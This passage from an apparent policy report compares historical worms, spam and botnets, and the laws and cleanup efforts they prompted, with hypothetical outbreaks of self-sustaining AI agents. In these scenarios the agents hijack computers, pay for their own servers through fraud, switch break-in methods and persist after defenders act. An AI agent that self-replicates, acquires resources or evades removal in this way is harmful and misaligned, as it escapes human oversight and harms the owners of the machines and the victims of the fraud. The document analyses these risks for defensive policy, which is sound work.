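In 1986 Congress limited the act to cases with a strong federal interest, such as crimes that crossed state lines or involved the computers of the federal government or certain banks. Amendments in 1996 extended it to computers used in interstate commerce, which now means almost anything connected to the internet. The law still did not define "access", a gap that GAO had pointed out in 1989. In *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003), the legal scholar Orin Kerr used email to illustrate the term's ambiguity. Someone who sends a message has not "entered" the recipient's internet provider in any ordinary sense, but the provider's computers have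 received and processed the message.

The meaning of "authorization" was just as uncertain. Some prosecutors argued that people committed a federal crime when they broke a website's terms of use or an employer's computer policy. Critics said the act covered a great deal of conduct that few people would consider criminal.

The best-known case is that of Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who downloaded millions of academic articles from the JSTOR archive through MIT's network in 2010 and 2011. Federal prosecutors eventually charged him with 13 felonies, most of them under the act. The charges could have brought decades in prison, though prosecutors also offered a plea deal of around six months. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before the trial. Members of Congress then proposed "Aaron's Law", which would have excluded violations of terms of use alone from the act, but it did not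 pass.

The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a license plate database. The court held, six to three, that a person "exceeds authorized access" by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was entitled to use the database for police work, so using it for a bad purpose did not exceed his authorized access.

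The ruling would not have helped Morris, whose worm entered computers he had no right to use. It is less clear whether it would have helped Swartz, because MIT let visitors use its network but had also tried to block his downloads. The worm did not cause the act's expansion, since the law was already two years old and Congress widened it for several reasons. But the Supreme Court did not settle even part of the act's meaning until more than thirty years after Morris released the worm. A law written hastily after an AI outbreak could also apply mostly to people who had nothing to do with one.

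### Whether there would be anyone to punish

A person who told an AI agent to break into computers and then lost control of it would be in much the same position as Morris. Under the appeals court's reasoning, they could not use the fact that the agent did more damage than expected as a defense. The law is harder to apply to a hobbyist whose agent, told to earn enough to pay for its own server, hijacks other people's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still generally requires either intentional access or intentional damage, and the hobbyist may have intended neither.

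Carelessness would probably not be enough for a criminal conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Second Circuit quoted a 1986 Senate report that said Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. A company that let an agent escape by accident might therefore avoid conviction, though its victims could still try to sue for negligence.

In both of the invented outbreaks, nobody knows who launched the first agent, so prosecutors would have no defendant. Morris was unusually easy to find. He had talked to friends about the worm, and investigators told Spafford that they had found copies of it in Morris's Cornell account. If investigators found whoever launched the first agent, a conviction might discourage others, but it would not stop the agents already running. Morris tried to stop his worm within hours of releasing it and failed.

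The lack of a culprit could also change whom legislators blame. In 1988, front-page coverage of the student who wrote the worm drew attention away from calls to hold software companies responsible. After an outbreak with no known author, legislators would be more likely to blame the developer that published the model's weights or the companies that rented out the servers.

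## Email worms and spam: how a daily harm became a background cost

In 1988 the Morris worm spread on a network with about half a million users. By 2000 several hundred million people were online, and one email worm could disrupt Ford, the British Parliament and the Pentagon within hours. Yet the strongest response to the worms of 1999 to 2003 came from Microsoft, whose software all the best-known ones attacked, rather than from governments. This suggests that the small number of voters on the network may not have been why Congress left software makers alone in 1988. If it had been, governments should have responded more strongly once so many more people were online.

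### The epidemics of 1999 to 2003

Melissa spread in March 1999 as a Word document attached to an email. When someone opened it, it sent itself to the first 50 entries in that person's address book. ILOVEYOU, which appeared in Asia on May 4, 2000, sent itself to every entry. Its attachment, disguised as a love letter from someone the recipient knew, was a program that overwrote picture and music files and tried to install password-stealing software. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), the Veterans Health Administration had received seven million ILOVEYOU messages by May 10, compared with 750,000 messages during the Melissa outbreak.

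The United States now had an FBI center responsible for warning of such attacks, but it did little good on the day the ILOVEYOU worm spread. The center heard about the worm at 5:45 a.m., spent about two hours trying to confirm the report, and posted an alert at 11:00. Of the 20 agencies GAO spoke to, 12 first learned of the worm from their own users. Some agencies then blocked all email that mentioned ILOVEYOU, including the instructions for dealing with the worm. Parts of the Department of Health and Human Services had email trouble for up to six days.

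Later worms spread without anyone opening an attachment. Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers on July 19, 2001, doubling about every 37 minutes, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Slammer spread in January 2003 through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. It doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached over 90% of the machines it could infect within ten minutes. It had no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing flight cancellations and cash machine outages. Many sites began blocking the traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

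Blaster followed in August 2003 and spread among home and office computers. Microsoft had released a fix less than four weeks earlier and later counted at least eight million infected machines. The worm's code contained a message telling Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, to stop making money and fix his software.

### Why the loss estimates are unreliable

*Computer Virus Impact*, a Voice of America report (Ruston, 2000), described how the consulting firm Computer Economics arrived at a loss of about $10 billion for ILOVEYOU's first week. An analyst there estimated that 45 million people had received the message and that half of them had suffered significant delays, losing $100 each. That comes to only $2.25 billion. The firm presumably added the rest because it expected the worm to keep spreading.

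Lost working time makes up much of the cost in such estimates. Computer Economics put the cost of Code Red at $2.6 billion, including $1.5 billion in lost productivity, according to Pinsent Masons' *Code Red cost $2.6 billion worldwide* (2001). But employers would have paid those workers anyway, and the workers could catch up on some of the work later.

*The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a report for Congress, compared the firm's figures with those of Mi2g, a British consultancy. Both firms sold security services, and outsiders could not check either model. The table adds the best available measure of each worm's spread.

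| Worm | Extent | Computer Economics | Mi2g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa, 1999 | No reliable count | $1.10 billion | $1.11 billion |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Perhaps 45 million recipients | $8.75 billion | $8.75 billion |
| Code Red, 2001 | Over 359,000 computers in a day | $2.75 billion | $2.62 billion |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 computers | $1.25 billion | $1.05 billion |
| SoBig, 2003 | No reliable count | $1.10 billion | $30.91 billion |
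| Blaster, 2003 | At least 8 million computers | Not listed | Not listed |

The firms differed by a factor of 28 on SoBig, another email worm. Their identical figures for ILOVEYOU are weak evidence of accuracy, since one firm may have relied on the other. GAO reported early estimates ranging from $100 million to over $10 billion and declined to choose among them. Computerworld's *'Love' Bug Damage Could Hit US$1 Billion* (2000) gave a figure of $80 million for Melissa, less than a tenth of what the firms later reported.

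Counts of infected machines are better, but they can also be badly wrong. *"Slammer" worm chokes the internet* (Knight, 2003) reported an early estimate of 250,000 from the antivirus company McAfee, while Moore and colleagues observed 74,856 infected addresses and treated that as a minimum. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) describes an overcount. Dutch police said the Bredolab botnet, which they had shut down, had infected 30 million machines, but one machine can show up under many internet addresses, and the true number was probably about three million. AI agents that moved between rented servers would be at least as hard to count.

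### A known suspect and no law to charge him under

Investigators traced ILOVEYOU to Manila within days. Their main suspect was Onel de Guzman, a former computing student whose college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program that stole passwords. The Philippines had no law against releasing a computer virus, so prosecutors charged him under one written mainly for credit card fraud. The justice department dropped the charges in August 2000 because that law did not apply. The United States could not extradite de Guzman either, since extradition required the act to be a crime in both countries. In an interview published in 2020, he admitted writing the worm and said he had wanted passwords to get online for free.

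President Joseph Estrada signed the Electronic Commerce Act in June 2000, about six weeks after the outbreak. The act punished hacking and spreading viruses with six months to three years in prison, but it could not apply to de Guzman because the Philippine constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Most of the act concerned the legal validity of electronic documents, and legislators had been working on it before the worm appeared. As Kingdon's account would suggest, the country got a computer crime law quickly because legislators could add it to an existing bill.

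### Microsoft stops work on Windows

On January 15, 2002, Gates emailed all of Microsoft's full-time staff to say that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. He told them to choose fixing a security problem over adding a feature when they couldn't do both. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo with scornful commentary. Gates had cited a change to the Outlook email program as a good example, and the article replied that Microsoft had made the change only after years of public humiliation.

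Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) attributes the memo to the attacks, naming Code Red, ILOVEYOU and Nimda, another worm from 2001. But people inside the company had also been working toward such a change. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security specialist Michael Howard recalls explaining software vulnerabilities to Gates at a two-hour meeting in December 2001 and giving him a book he had co-written on secure programming. Gates read it within days. Another executive, Craig Mundie, was already proposing the program that the memo announced.

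Microsoft then stopped developing Windows so that its programmers could learn to write safer code and search the existing code for flaws. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, the plan was for 7,000 programmers to spend February on this. The work ran well past February and cost the company about $100 million. No government had ordered it. Gates gave a commercial reason in his memo, that customers would not use Microsoft's new internet services unless they trusted its software.

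The halt had limited immediate effect, since Slammer and Blaster both came after it. The review missed the flaw that Blaster used, which was still present in Windows Server 2003, the next version of Windows to be released, although the worm did not infect that version. Microsoft had fixed the flaws that both worms used before the worms appeared, so the main difficulty was now getting people to install fixes. Gates had written in the memo that customers should get fixes automatically, and in August 2004 a major update to Windows XP pressed users to turn on automatic updates and switched on a firewall by default. That update probably did more for ordinary users than any law of the period.

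Microsoft could do this because it controlled the software on most of the world's personal computers. After an AI outbreak, Microsoft and other software makers could still send fixes to the machines that agents were trying to enter. But the developer of an open-weight model could not fix the agents themselves this way, because whoever holds a copy of the weights decides what to install.

### Spam after Congress acted

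Spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk, usually to sell something. In the CAN-SPAM Act, which became law in December 2003, Congress put unsolicited commercial email at over half of all email, up from an estimated 7% in 2001.

The act banned false sender information and misleading subject lines, and required senders to give a postal address and a way to opt out. A business could still email anyone who had not opted out. The act also overrode most state laws on spam, including a California law that would have required the recipient's consent first. The criminologist Alex Kigerl tested the act's effect in 2009 using a large collection of spam and found no observable change in the amount people received. That isn't surprising, since many spammers were abroad or sent their messages through hijacked computers, and those already committing fraud had little reason to add a postal address.

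In January 2004 Bill Gates told the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved within two years. He suggested making each sender's computer solve a small puzzle, or charging senders a fee when recipients rejected their messages. Either measure would barely affect ordinary users but would heavily burden anyone sending millions of messages. Neither came into general use.

Spam's share of email kept rising, reaching 80% to 90% in the years before 2012, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). Fortune's *Why email spam is on the decline* (2013) reported a fall to 72.1% in 2012, and by 2024 the security company Kaspersky put the figure at a little under half. Advertising prices may explain part of the early decline. Kaspersky estimated that getting one person to click on a link cost about $4.45 through spam and about 10 cents through a Facebook advertisement.

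Filters meanwhile hid most of the remaining spam from users. A large email provider can detect the same message arriving in thousands of accounts, learn from the messages that users mark as junk, and block computers known to send spam. So Gates was roughly right about what many users would experience, but wrong about how it would happen and about the spam itself, which providers still had to receive and sort.

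### What spam costs each user

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society lost about $100 for every dollar they received. The revenue estimate drew on studies by computer scientists who had infiltrated spam operations. In one study, from 2008, a team at the University of California recorded 28 sales from about 350 million messages. Spam at that success rate is profitable only because sending each message costs almost nothing and other people bear the cost of dealing with it.

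Oddly, a passage from the published article, quoted by the New Statesman, gives the $20 billion as the worldwide cost. It makes a large difference to the cost per user. About 240 million Americans and 2.4 billion people worldwide used the internet in 2012, so the two readings give:

$20 billion ÷ 240 million = about $83 per American user per year, or 23 cents a day

$20 billion ÷ 2.4 billion = about $8 per user worldwide per year, or 2 cents a day

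On the same basis, spammers and their merchants earned about 8 cents a year per user worldwide. Even on the higher estimate, each person's daily loss is too small to be worth complaining about.

### How the harm became normal

Individuals have little reason to demand action against a harm spread this thinly, and companies absorb much of the remaining cost. Email providers pay for filters and extra servers, and banks refund many fraudulent charges. Customers eventually pay through higher prices, but never see a separate bill. Companies also tend to keep quiet about attacks, because publicity can frighten customers and investors. Cashell and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of American organizations in which only 30% of those that had suffered intrusions reported them to the police.

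By the following year, at least one observer thought that businesses already budgeted for worms. The computer scientists Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson had estimated that a worst-case worm could do $50 billion or more of damage, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004). In *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, Donelan asked whether a worm would add much to the cost of owning Windows computers, since some people already rebuilt theirs several times a year, and he called it "business as usual".

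Anderson and colleagues observe that filtering has made spam much less noticeable to most citizens than terrorism is. Someone who sees two junk messages a day cannot tell that the provider blocked a hundred others, so better filters weaken the demand for other measures against spam. Criminals weaken it further by staying inconspicuous. Online criminals also get shorter sentences than robbers do, which Anderson and colleagues think is probably because impersonal crimes cause less resentment.

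Few victims were angry enough to campaign. A volunteer group, the Coalition Against Unsolicited Commercial Email, pressed for a stricter law than CAN-SPAM, but the direct marketing industry had far more money at stake, and Congress chose the opt-out rule the industry preferred. The quiet outbreak, in which 500,000 people lose about $30 each, could easily draw as little protest. Banks would refund the charges and improve their fraud detection, and most people would never hear that AI agents were involved.

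### Whether this was complacency

One could reasonably call all this successful adaptation. People kept an email system that lets strangers write to one another, at a modest cost. A discussant of Rao and Reiley's paper made a similar argument in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), treating $8 billion to $20 billion a year as the price of open email. Evidence on payment fraud also supports this view. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), the follow-up to the 2012 study by Anderson and colleagues, found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value in seven years but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. In *The Cost of Cybercrime*, Schneier (2019) reported the view of Richard Clayton, one of the follow-up's researchers, that "we're winning".

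The case for complacency is based on how governments and companies divided their spending. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the world spent about $400 million on law enforcement against cybercrime in 2010. They put spending on defense at roughly $3.4 billion a year for antivirus software and $10 billion for companies' general precautions. One botnet, which sent a third of all spam in 2010, earned its owners about $2.7 million, while spam prevention probably cost over a billion dollars worldwide. The researchers concluded that societies should spend less on protection and much more on catching criminals, and the 2019 study came to broadly the same view. The totals are uncertain, though. The 2019 study put defense in the tens of dollars per person, while Clayton (2020) used about $100 in a talk.

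There is some evidence that going after spammers' suppliers could reduce spam. In November 2008 internet providers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose customers controlled several large botnets, and the world's spam fell by more than half almost overnight, although it recovered within months. In 2011 Kirill Levchenko and colleagues found that a few banks processed the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods they studied. But a police force that arrests a spammer pays the full cost while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries, and Anderson and colleagues blamed Russia in particular for not cooperating. They also thought that exaggerated counts of attackers had led some police forces to regard online crime as too large and scattered to tackle, even though a few gangs were behind much of it.

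Users seem to have adapted sensibly, since a filter was cheap and nothing else they could do would have helped. Governments have less of an excuse for leaving most of the work to filters, which stopped the messages but not the networks of hijacked computers that sent them. Criminals could rent those networks for other purposes, eventually including ransomware.

Spam was also limited because spammers needed buyers, and many had reason to stop once other kinds of advertising became cheaper. A population of self-sustaining agents might not have that limit. If banks blocked most of the agents' fraud, those that still covered their costs would keep running and could spend some of the money on more copies or better methods. So even if the losses from 5,000 agents were reasonable to tolerate, leaving those agents alone could lead to larger losses later.

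## Conficker and Mirai: infections that outlasted the response

Conficker, a Windows worm released in November 2008, was still spreading in factories in 2026. Its operators lost control of most infected machines within months, but nobody managed to clean them. Mirai, which hijacked household devices in 2016, passed to new operators when one of its creators published the code. These two infections are the closest precedents for a population of AI agents that persists after news coverage fades.

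### How Conficker spread

On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released an urgent fix for a flaw that let attackers run programs on Windows computers over a network. Conficker began using the flaw four weeks later. On November 20, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were trying to break into a monitoring system at the research institute SRI International. By nine the next morning the figure was 115,000 an hour, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. One security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009.

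A second version, released in late December, also guessed weak passwords and copied itself onto USB drives, which carried it to computers with no internet connection. The worm infected computers in the British, French and German militaries. Most estimates of the total were above five million computers, and one was as high as 15 million.

Conficker joined the machines it infected into a botnet, a large network of hijacked computers controlled together. Every day, each machine generated the same list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. The operators could predict the list, so they needed to register only one address on it to reach the whole botnet.

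### Cutting the operators off

Researchers who took the code apart could also predict the list, but they had to block every address on it every day. The security company FireEye had tried this against a spam botnet called Srizbi in 2008 and stopped after about two weeks because it cost too much.

In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the registries that run domain endings such as .com formed the Conficker Working Group. It had no official sponsor, and most of its core members already knew one another. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its registration fees. The Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block the worm's addresses ending in .cn. The group pointed the worm's addresses at "sinkholes", servers that recorded which machines contacted them but gave those machines no commands.

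The operators responded with a version that drew on 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 endings, mostly national ones such as .in for India. Infected machines could also pass updates directly to each other. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate, and nearly all did. But members failed to register a few addresses in March, and nearly a million machines in total moved to the new version.

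News coverage focused on April 1, when these machines would start using the longer list. The group expected no catastrophe that day, and nothing happened. In Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown*, Andre DiMino of the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks malware, worried that the hype had left users thinking they were immune. About 5.5 million internet addresses still showed infections.

A week later the operators used the direct channel to install fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million people bought it for $50 to $100. The operators then abandoned the botnet. They may have done so because Conficker had grown so large and conspicuous that it was "too hot to use", an explanation that *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) takes from the journalist Mark Bowden. If so, the alarm about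 Conficker may have protected people as much as the blocking did.

### What the group's members said afterwards

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members. Nearly all thought they had kept the botnet from its operators, but those who counted clean-up as a goal called it an "absolute failure" or something similar.

They were also scathing about the US government. One described its part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Officials read the group's mailing lists but seldom shared anything in return, and some presented the group's research in classified briefings without credit. US-CERT, the government's emergency response team, joined the lists only in mid-March. That May, President Barack Obama called the response to Conficker disorganized.

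The criticism is a little one-sided, since the group relied on SRI's government-funded analysis of the worm. The members also disagreed about what they wanted from the US government. Some thought American leadership would have politicized the effort and made foreign cooperation harder, which seems plausible given how much depended on China. The members did agree that the police should do more.

Most members were volunteers who fitted the work around full-time jobs, and they never agreed on when they could stop. Several described burnout, and some national registries eventually dropped out. One member thought another botnet, Zeus, had grown so big because everyone was busy with Conficker.

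### Why the machines stayed infected

Conficker's copies needed no orders to keep spreading. Asghari and colleagues studied the sinkhole records for 62 countries and found that infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, well over a year after the group had cut the operators off. The number then fell by a roughly constant share each week, about 0.9% in the median country. Over a year that comes to:

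1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) = about 37%

At that rate the number of infected machines halves every 18 months. Nearly a million remained after six years.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centers that traced infected machines and helped their owners through internet providers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up any faster. Providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. But about 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more serious threat at the time, also appeared in the Conficker records, so a harmless infection was a useful sign of a vulnerable machine. (Comparing the records day by day gave a lower figure, 6%.)

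Bekker estimated that up to 500,000 machines were still exposed in 2019. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reported over 2.5 million infections during 2017, but that count probably includes machines infected more than once. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025) covers the 2016 discovery of Conficker at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany.

The remaining infections are often in industrial plants, where computers may be decades old and hard to take offline. Carhart and Hoff (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, describe what happens when an infection causes no obvious trouble for years. Antivirus subscriptions lapse, firewall exceptions accumulate, and nobody notices because the plant keeps running. The staff take the lack of an accident as evidence of safety, much as NASA did with the O-rings. Dragos,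 which employs Carhart and Hoff, sells help with such infections and has a reason to make them sound urgent, but Carhart and Hoff also warn that a careless clean-up can do more damage than the worm.

### Mirai and the household devices

Mirai searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers, and tried to log in using a list of 62 usernames and passwords, many of them factory defaults. This let it spread without a software flaw. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports that it took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours in August 2016 and peaked at about 600,000. The operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped responding. The devices' owners had little reason to notice or care.

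On September 30, one of Mirai's authors, Paras Jha, posted its source code on a hacker forum. On October 21, attackers used Mirai against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites by name. The Washington Times (2017) named Netflix and Twitter among the sites affected. Their servers were working, but many people in the United States and Europe could not reach them for much of the day.

Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman pleaded guilty in December 2017 to running the botnet. Jha and White had owned a company that sold protection against such attacks, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017). Vanian (2017), in *Mirai Botnet*, linked the pleas to the October attack on Dyn, which had made Mirai famous. However, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* does not mention Dyn, and states that the men's involvement with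 the original Mirai ended when Jha posted the code. The first conviction for the October attack came four years after it, in 2020, when someone who had been a minor at the time and had not written the malware pleaded guilty to taking part. The intended target had been Sony's PlayStation network.

By then the code had many users. Antonakakis and colleagues found dozens of variants, whose operators competed for the same devices and removed one another's software. In November 2016 one variant knocked Deutsche Telekom customers offline. The number of infections fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. Restarting a device erased Mirai, but Mirai could reinfect it if the password stayed the same.

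The decline didn't last. In 2025 a botnet called Aisuru, built on Mirai's code, launched attacks of nearly 30 terabits per second, almost 50 times the size of a record-setting Mirai attack in September 2016. Unrelated malware called Badbox has spread through similar devices and is common on cheap Android TV boxes. NCSC Ireland reports that Shadowserver has cut off nearly 3 million Badbox-infected devices from the criminals' servers since March 2025.

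### How long the law took

Legislators in California, Britain and the European Union eventually required manufacturers to make connected devices safer. The table shows how long after the attack on Dyn each requirement came.

| Duty | Formal proposal | Start date | Years after Dyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 327: reasonable security features | February 2017 | January 1, 2020 | 3.2 |
| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act: no shared default passwords | November 2021 | April 29, 2024 | 7.5 |
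| EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited flaws | September 2022 | September 11, 2026 | 9.9 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and updates | September 2022 | December 11, 2027 | 11.1 |

Under SB 327, a device that people can log in to from outside the home network meets the standard if it has its own unique password or makes the owner set one before first use. Only public lawyers, such as the state attorney general, can enforce the law. The UK act also makes manufacturers state how long they will provide security updates, though it sets no minimum. Fines under the act can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Both laws remained in force in 2026.

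The Cyber Resilience Act is much broader and covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the other duties are still a year away. The EU's earlier security rules for wireless devices took effect in August 2025.

A December 2020 US law set security standards only for devices that federal agencies buy. Congress never imposed a general security duty on manufacturers.

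Much of the delay was deliberate. In California, a senator introduced the bill within four months of the attack, the legislature and governor took another 19 months to enact it, and manufacturers then had 15 months to prepare. The EU gave manufacturers three years to meet the main duties. Britain began with a voluntary code in 2018.

Mirai's influence is clearest in the rules on passwords, which address the exact weakness it used. The British government cited Mirai when it argued for its law. But California's SB 327 also grew out of worries about toys and appliances that recorded their owners, and the EU proposed its Cyber Resilience Act after many other attacks, including the WannaCry worm of 2017. Mirai probably sped up the California and UK laws and shaped what they required. The Cyber Resilience Act seems more likely than those laws to have come about without Mirai.

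These laws also do little about devices people already own. None of the three applies in Brazil, Colombia or Vietnam, which together accounted for 41.5% of early Mirai infections. Manufacturers may still find it cheaper to sell one safe model everywhere.

### What would carry over to AI agents

Device owners would be almost as indifferent to a rogue AI as they were to these infections. Someone whose TV box hosts part of an AI agent may lose nothing except a little electricity, while the agent defrauds people in another country. Mirai's source code is also a close parallel to open weights, because arresting its creators did not remove the copies others had already downloaded.

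The Working Group's main success would be much harder to repeat against a self-sustaining AI agent. Conficker could do nothing new without instructions from its operators, so the group contained it by cutting off their access. A self-sustaining agent has no operator, and although its copies might share a payment account or message board that defenders could block, they could move to another one. The code would contain no fixed list from which researchers could predict where.

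An agent could also change how it breaks in. Banning shared passwords is a good defense against Mirai, but an agent like the Toronto worm would look for another weakness.

The clean-up figures are discouraging even if the agents do not adapt. If 5,000 agents stopped copying themselves and disappeared at Conficker's median rate, about 500 would still be running after five years. If their number would otherwise double every three days, keeping it steady would require a removal rate about 180 times higher. This comparison overstates the gap, because new infections offset some of the Conficker clean-up and few providers treated the worm as urgent.

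Defenders would have two advantages that they lacked against Conficker. Conficker used so little of a computer's power that owners rarely noticed it, but a language model needs far more, so an agent that runs one on a hijacked device would be harder to hide. Agents on rented servers would also have to keep paying for them, whereas Conficker could stay on a forgotten machine for years at no cost. Both advantages would shrink as capable models became smaller and cheaper to run.

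## WannaCry and NotPetya: naming a culprit and assigning the costs

In May and June 2017, two worms used the same leaked American hacking tool to lock or destroy data around the world. Within eight months of each attack, several governments had publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. But none of the people they accused has stood trial, and the victims and their insurers bore almost all the cost.

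### One leaked tool, two worms

The tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take full control of another machine without the user doing anything. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed it. The New York Times later reported that the agency knew about the flaw for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

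WannaCry appeared on May 12. It encrypted the files on a computer, demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock them, and searched for more machines to infect. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's National Audit Office. The worm stopped spreading that evening because a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address he had found in its code. He didn't know at the time that each copy checked the address and shut down if it got an answer. Halstead and Righetti (2026) describe this kill switch as accidental in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They estimate that without such limits WannaCry or NotPetya could have done about $100 billion of damage.

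Nobody aimed WannaCry at Britain's National Health Service (NHS), but it disrupted 81 of the 236 NHS trusts in England and infected 595 family doctors' practices, as Tripwire's *WannaCry affected 34% of NHS trusts in England, investigation finds* reported from the audit. Hospitals canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and emergency patients in five areas had to travel further. This resembles the hypothetical disruptive outbreak, in which agents disable hospitals while looking for processing power. The government responded mainly with money, including £150 million over three years for NHS computer security. New security duties for hospitals took effect in May 2018, but the EU had adopted the directive behind them in July 2016, ten months before WannaCry.

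NotPetya began on June 27 in Ukraine. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, accounting software that Ukrainian businesses used to send tax data to the government, and distributed the worm through the software's updates. Inside a network, it spread using EternalBlue and passwords it collected from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could endanger many patched ones. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had no way to restore the files.

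NotPetya entered the network of the American drug company Merck through a server in its Ukrainian office. It took down about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and over 40,000 in the end, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a New Jersey Appellate Division ruling in the insurance case that followed. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) put its loss at $300 million.

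### Where the $10 billion estimate came from

The usual figure for NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Donald Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Andy Greenberg for a 2018 Wired article. The White House did not publish its calculation.

Greenberg also listed losses at six large companies, totaling about $2.3 billion. Merck later raised its estimate from $870 million to $1.4 billion, bringing the total for the six to $2.8 billion. The remaining $7 billion or so would have to be losses to smaller companies, the Ukrainian government, and customers and suppliers of the businesses that stopped, which is plausible but hard to check. Halstead and Righetti distrust most damage estimates for earlier worms, yet they also arrive at roughly $10 billion for NotPetya, and about $1 billion for WannaCry. The NotPetya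 figure is probably the right order of magnitude.

Axios also cited the security company ESET as saying that Ukraine suffered 80% of the damage. That figure probably refers to infected machines rather than financial losses, since six foreign companies alone lost more than a fifth of the estimated $10 billion total.

### How long attribution took

Private researchers linked both attacks to known hacking groups within days. On May 15 Neel Mehta of Google pointed out that an early version of WannaCry shared code with malware from Lazarus, a group that researchers had already tied to North Korea. Three days after the NotPetya outbreak, ESET linked it to a group known for attacking Ukraine. Shared code suggests a common author, but attackers can copy one another's work or plant false clues, so governments wanted other evidence before accusing a state.

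| Step | WannaCry (May 2017) | NotPetya (June 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Private researchers find a link | 3 days | 3 days |
| Governments make coordinated statements | December 2017, 7 months | February 2018, 8 months |
| US imposes sanctions | September 2018, 16 months | March 2018, 9 months |
| US makes criminal charges public | September 2018, 16 months | October 2020, 40 months |
| EU imposes sanctions | July 2020, 39 months | July 2020, 37 months |

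The CIA had reportedly concluded with high confidence by November 2017 that Russian military intelligence created NotPetya, but the public statements came three months later. Part of the delay was diplomatic. Segal (2018), in *Cyber Week in Review*, lists the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Denmark as the governments that joined in the statements. The White House promised "international consequences" but would not specify them, according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018).

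The United States charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry and six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility, and neither has handed anyone over.

Investigators of an AI outbreak might have less evidence of who was responsible. If the agents ran on open weights, thousands of people could have identical copies of the model. Agents that wrote new code for each break-in would also leave fewer of the code similarities that gave researchers their first lead in 2017.

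### Whether Russia and North Korea changed their behavior

Neither country is known to have released another worm that did comparable damage worldwide. Public accusation may have deterred them, but there are other good explanations. Tools as powerful as EternalBlue seldom leak. Worms are also hard to control, and NotPetya spread back into Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft. Halstead and Righetti add that states usually have better uses for their best hackers, such as spying.

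Both governments kept hacking. North Korean hackers concentrated on stealing cryptocurrency, and the FBI blamed them for taking about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. As it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, which also cut the remote link to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Western governments blamed Russia for that attack in under three months, much faster than they had attributed WannaCry or NotPetya, but quicker attribution had not stopped the attacks.

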